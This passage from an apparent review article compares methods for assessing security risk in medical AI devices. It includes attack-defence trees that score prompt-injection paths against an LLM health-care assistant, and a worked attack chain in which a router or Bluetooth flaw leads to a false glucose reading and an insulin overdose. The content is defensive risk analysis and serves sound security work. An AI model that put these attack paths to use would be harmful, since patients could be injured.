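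Mitra and colleagues' worked example is an attack on d-Nav through a home router with a known flaw. SAM produced nine steps, from finding the patient's network to a wrong dose of insulin. The attacker performs only the first six, and the last three are consequences. The order is also wrong, because the attacker changes the reading in the fifth step but doesn't calculate the false value until the sixth. A security analyst would notice this at once, and Mitra and colleagues expect analysts to check the output.

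SAM does not rate severity or likelihood, so a team with 50 such attacks would still need another method to rank them. It also does not account for existing safeguards, so the analyst has to remove attacks that the device already prevents. Its instructions to the language model name only one targeted device and one known flaw at a time. SAM can therefore connect a router flaw to an overdose, but its procedure does not require combining a flaw in the phone with one in the glucose meter, so an analyst would have to add the second flaw by hand.

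Flaws without a CVE entry, including most weaknesses in trained models, don't appear in the third stage. A companion tool, MedAIScout, searches research papers for attacks on similar models. Mitra and colleagues tried it on five devices, and it found relevant attacks for four. *SAMD* (2026) describes an automated tool for STPA-Sec analysis of medical AI, but it concentrates on false data that reaches a model in use, so poisoned training data would need a separate analysis.

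### Scoring a whole path: attack-defence trees

SAM describes attacks without scoring them. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score complete paths through a system. Their example is a health-care assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and uses outside tools such as translators. They draw one attack-defence tree for each of three attacker goals: to manipulate medical advice, to obtain patient records, or to make the records unavailable. The branches also show the defences that make a step harder.

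Each step at the bottom of a tree gets a CVSS 3.1 exploitability value, usually taken from a published flaw that works similarly. Simple rules then carry these values up the tree.

| How the steps are connected | Value passed up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | The highest | The attacker picks the easiest |
| All are necessary | The lowest | The hardest step decides |
| One step prepares the next | The lower of the two | The attacker has to manage both |

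The analyst counts the impact only at the top, where the attacker reaches the goal, which avoids counting the same harm at several steps. It also allows a minor flaw to belong to a path with a serious outcome, which the example of the phone and the meter requires.

For prompt injection, the attacker first needs some control over what the model receives. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider five ways to get it: taking over a user's account (2.84), taking over the user's computer (3.89), being a malicious user (2.84), stealing an access key (2.07) and intercepting the traffic (2.22). The highest of these values equals that of the injection itself, so the path's value is also 3.89. A High impact on integrity adds 3.60, which brings the score to 7.5.

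Of the 15 paths in the three trees, 13 score 7.5, one scores 6.5 and one 5.9. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had found that CVSS metrics vary little for single attacks on language models, and Nagaraja and Bahsi then argued that scoring whole paths would let CVSS distinguish between attacks. The initial scores hardly support this. Nagaraja and Bahsi respond that they chose serious attacks over the internet and assumed no defences, and that the change in score after adding a defence matters more than the starting score.

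The comparison of defences is indeed more informative. This is the result for prompt injection, with the cost of each control on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Defence | Path exploitability | Score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Make all five ways in harder | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and separate the model's inputs | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
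| Make all five ways in harder and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting one entry point achieves little because the attacker can use another. Cleaning the inputs lowers the score more than protecting the computers does, and some of the controls involved are cheap. A list of separate CVSS scores wouldn't show either result.

In the last row, human approval does not change the score, because getting in is already the harder part of the attack path. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend it as an extra safeguard, but a hospital that chose defences by score would probably drop it, since it is also the most expensive. For a patient, a clinician who can reject a dangerous recommendation may be the most important defence. The trees also leave monitoring and logging out of the score, so they inherit CVSS's poor coverage of detectability.

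Taking the lowest value along a path also ignores the path's length. If every step succeeds half the time, a one-step attack works in 50% of attempts and a five-step attack in about 3%. Both would get the same score if all their steps had equal exploitability values.

### The phone and the meter in an attack tree

The same rules can be applied to the glucose attack, with reading the phone as the preparation and falsifying the Bluetooth readings as the main step. Nagaraja and Bahsi also replace the main step's Attack Complexity with the value that most of the preparatory steps have. The phone flaw has Low complexity, so the Bluetooth step becomes Low too, and its exploitability rises from 1.620 to 2.835. The phone flaw now has the lower exploitability, 1.835, and the path scores 5.5.

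The Bluetooth attack alone scores 5.3, so an attack that requires two flaws scores higher than one that requires a single flaw. Reading the phone doesn't make it easier to get between the monitor and the app, so the rule is hard to justify here. Ties between Low and High complexity also count as High, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative, but High complexity lowers the score, so Low would be the cautious choice.

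The tree does show why the phone is worth repairing. If an update made the phone attack highly complex, the path's score would fall from 5.5 to 4.7. The phone's own score of 3.3 does not reflect this benefit. However, the analyst has to treat the phone's data as either necessary for the attack or irrelevant to it, and in the glucose example the data are helpful but not necessary.

### Risk profiles for individual patients

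Elnawawy and colleagues proposed risk profiles that follow each patient over time, and their group later developed the idea in *ROAST* (2026). *ROAST* counts an attack as successful if it moves the patient from a safe state to an unsafe one. It calculates how severe an attack's impact would be at each moment in the patient's data, and the sequence of these values forms the profile. It then groups patients with similar profiles. For the 12 people in the OhioT1DM diabetes dataset, the researchers used two groups, one more vulnerable than the other.

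The profiles affect how well a defence works. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) tested an anomaly detector (a program that flags unusual readings) trained on all patients without distinction. The detector caught a larger share of the false readings for a less vulnerable patient than for a more vulnerable one. The more vulnerable patient had a higher proportion of abnormal glucose values even without an attack, so false high readings probably stood out less. *ROAST* proposes using the risk profiles to select the training data instead.

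This is the only proposal that assesses an individual patient at a particular time instead of an average patient. But it measures only the impact of an attack, so a team would still have to rate exploitability. The impact values come from recorded glucose data and a model's predictions, not from actual injuries. With 12 patients, the boundary between the two groups is uncertain.

A profile also requires past data from the patient. A manufacturer has no such data for future customers when it applies for authorisation, or for a new user on the first day, when a false reading may be hardest to recognise. The manufacturer could start everyone in the more vulnerable group and relax the checks later. It would also have to protect the profiles, because an attacker could use them to find the most vulnerable patients and the hours when they are most at risk.

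### Clinicians' ratings in medical imaging

Clinicians could help judge the damage from an altered scan, but medical imaging seems to lack methods for including their judgement in a security risk assessment. The nearest example is the evaluation of attacks in *When Background Matters* (2026). Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, reviewed 30 cases for each type of image. They compared a model's normal output with its output under attack and used five-point scales to rate the effect on clinical reasoning and the quality of the altered image, among other things.

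These ratings could support the damage and detection scores in an FMEA. They are more informative than a success rate alone, since a wrong word in a report may not change the treatment. However, the interns saw the normal and altered output side by side, whereas a clinician at work sees only one. The ratings also don't cover how an attacker would get the image into a hospital's system or how many patients it would affect. A risk assessment would need a security specialist to judge the first and someone who knows the hospital's workflow to judge the second.

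### Would combining the existing methods be enough?

Chase and colleagues think manufacturers can extend existing practices, such as threat models and inventories of software components, to cover medical AI, and doubt that it requires an entirely new approach. One natural combination is to find threats with STRIDE, score the flaws with CVSS and judge the harm to patients under ISO 14971.

This combination works well for a single flaw in a known device. For the Bluetooth attack, STRIDE lists tampering with the link, CVSS rates how exploitable it is, and the safety team traces the false reading to an overdose. The combination also addresses the complaint that CVSS scores an outage of an insulin system the same way as an outage of a web shop, because the safety team rates the harm separately.

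Whether the analysis catches the phone flaw depends on the order of work. If the security team passes on only flaws of medium severity or higher, the safety team never hears about a flaw that scores 3.3. If the safety team starts with the overdose and asks what would help someone cause it, it will probably consider the meal records. ISO 14971 allows this order, which is close to what STPA-Sec does. The existing methods can therefore handle combined flaws, but only if someone looks for them before discarding the low scores.

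The combination has mixed success with the other gaps.

| Gap | What the combined methods can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Devices chosen by the patient | Treat every outside device as untrusted and check its data | Judging how a new flaw in one brand affects the patients who use it |
| Differences between patients and hours | Estimate the probability of harm for separate groups | Risk for one person at one time |
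| Responsibility for repairs | Record an owner for each control | Making another company act |
| Models that keep learning | Repeat the analysis for each new version | Adaptive models without fixed versions |
| Outputs that vary | Repeat each test and use the failure rate as part of the probability | Rare failures and attackers who keep trying |

Assessing groups of patients separately can make a large difference. If a false reading leads to harm in one case in 50 on average, the rate could be one in 10 for the most vulnerable tenth of patients and one in 90 for everyone else. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer assess these two groups separately, and the risk might be acceptable for one but not the other. But a team first has to suspect that the groups differ, and patient profiles like those in *ROAST* could supply the evidence.

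When outputs vary, the team has to consider repeated attempts as well as the success rate of a single attempt. An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts. A safety team used to accidental faults might take 30% as the probability, even though an attacker can try again.

The combination does least to address responsibility. A manufacturer can write "router vendor" next to a flaw, but that doesn't oblige the vendor to repair it. Chase and colleagues recommend contracts and service-level agreements that set out each party's duties, which can work between a manufacturer and its cloud provider or a hospital. But a diabetes app's manufacturer usually has no contract with the company that made the patient's phone or router. Its only dependable option is to design the app so that a false reading from either device can't lead directly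 to a dangerous dose.
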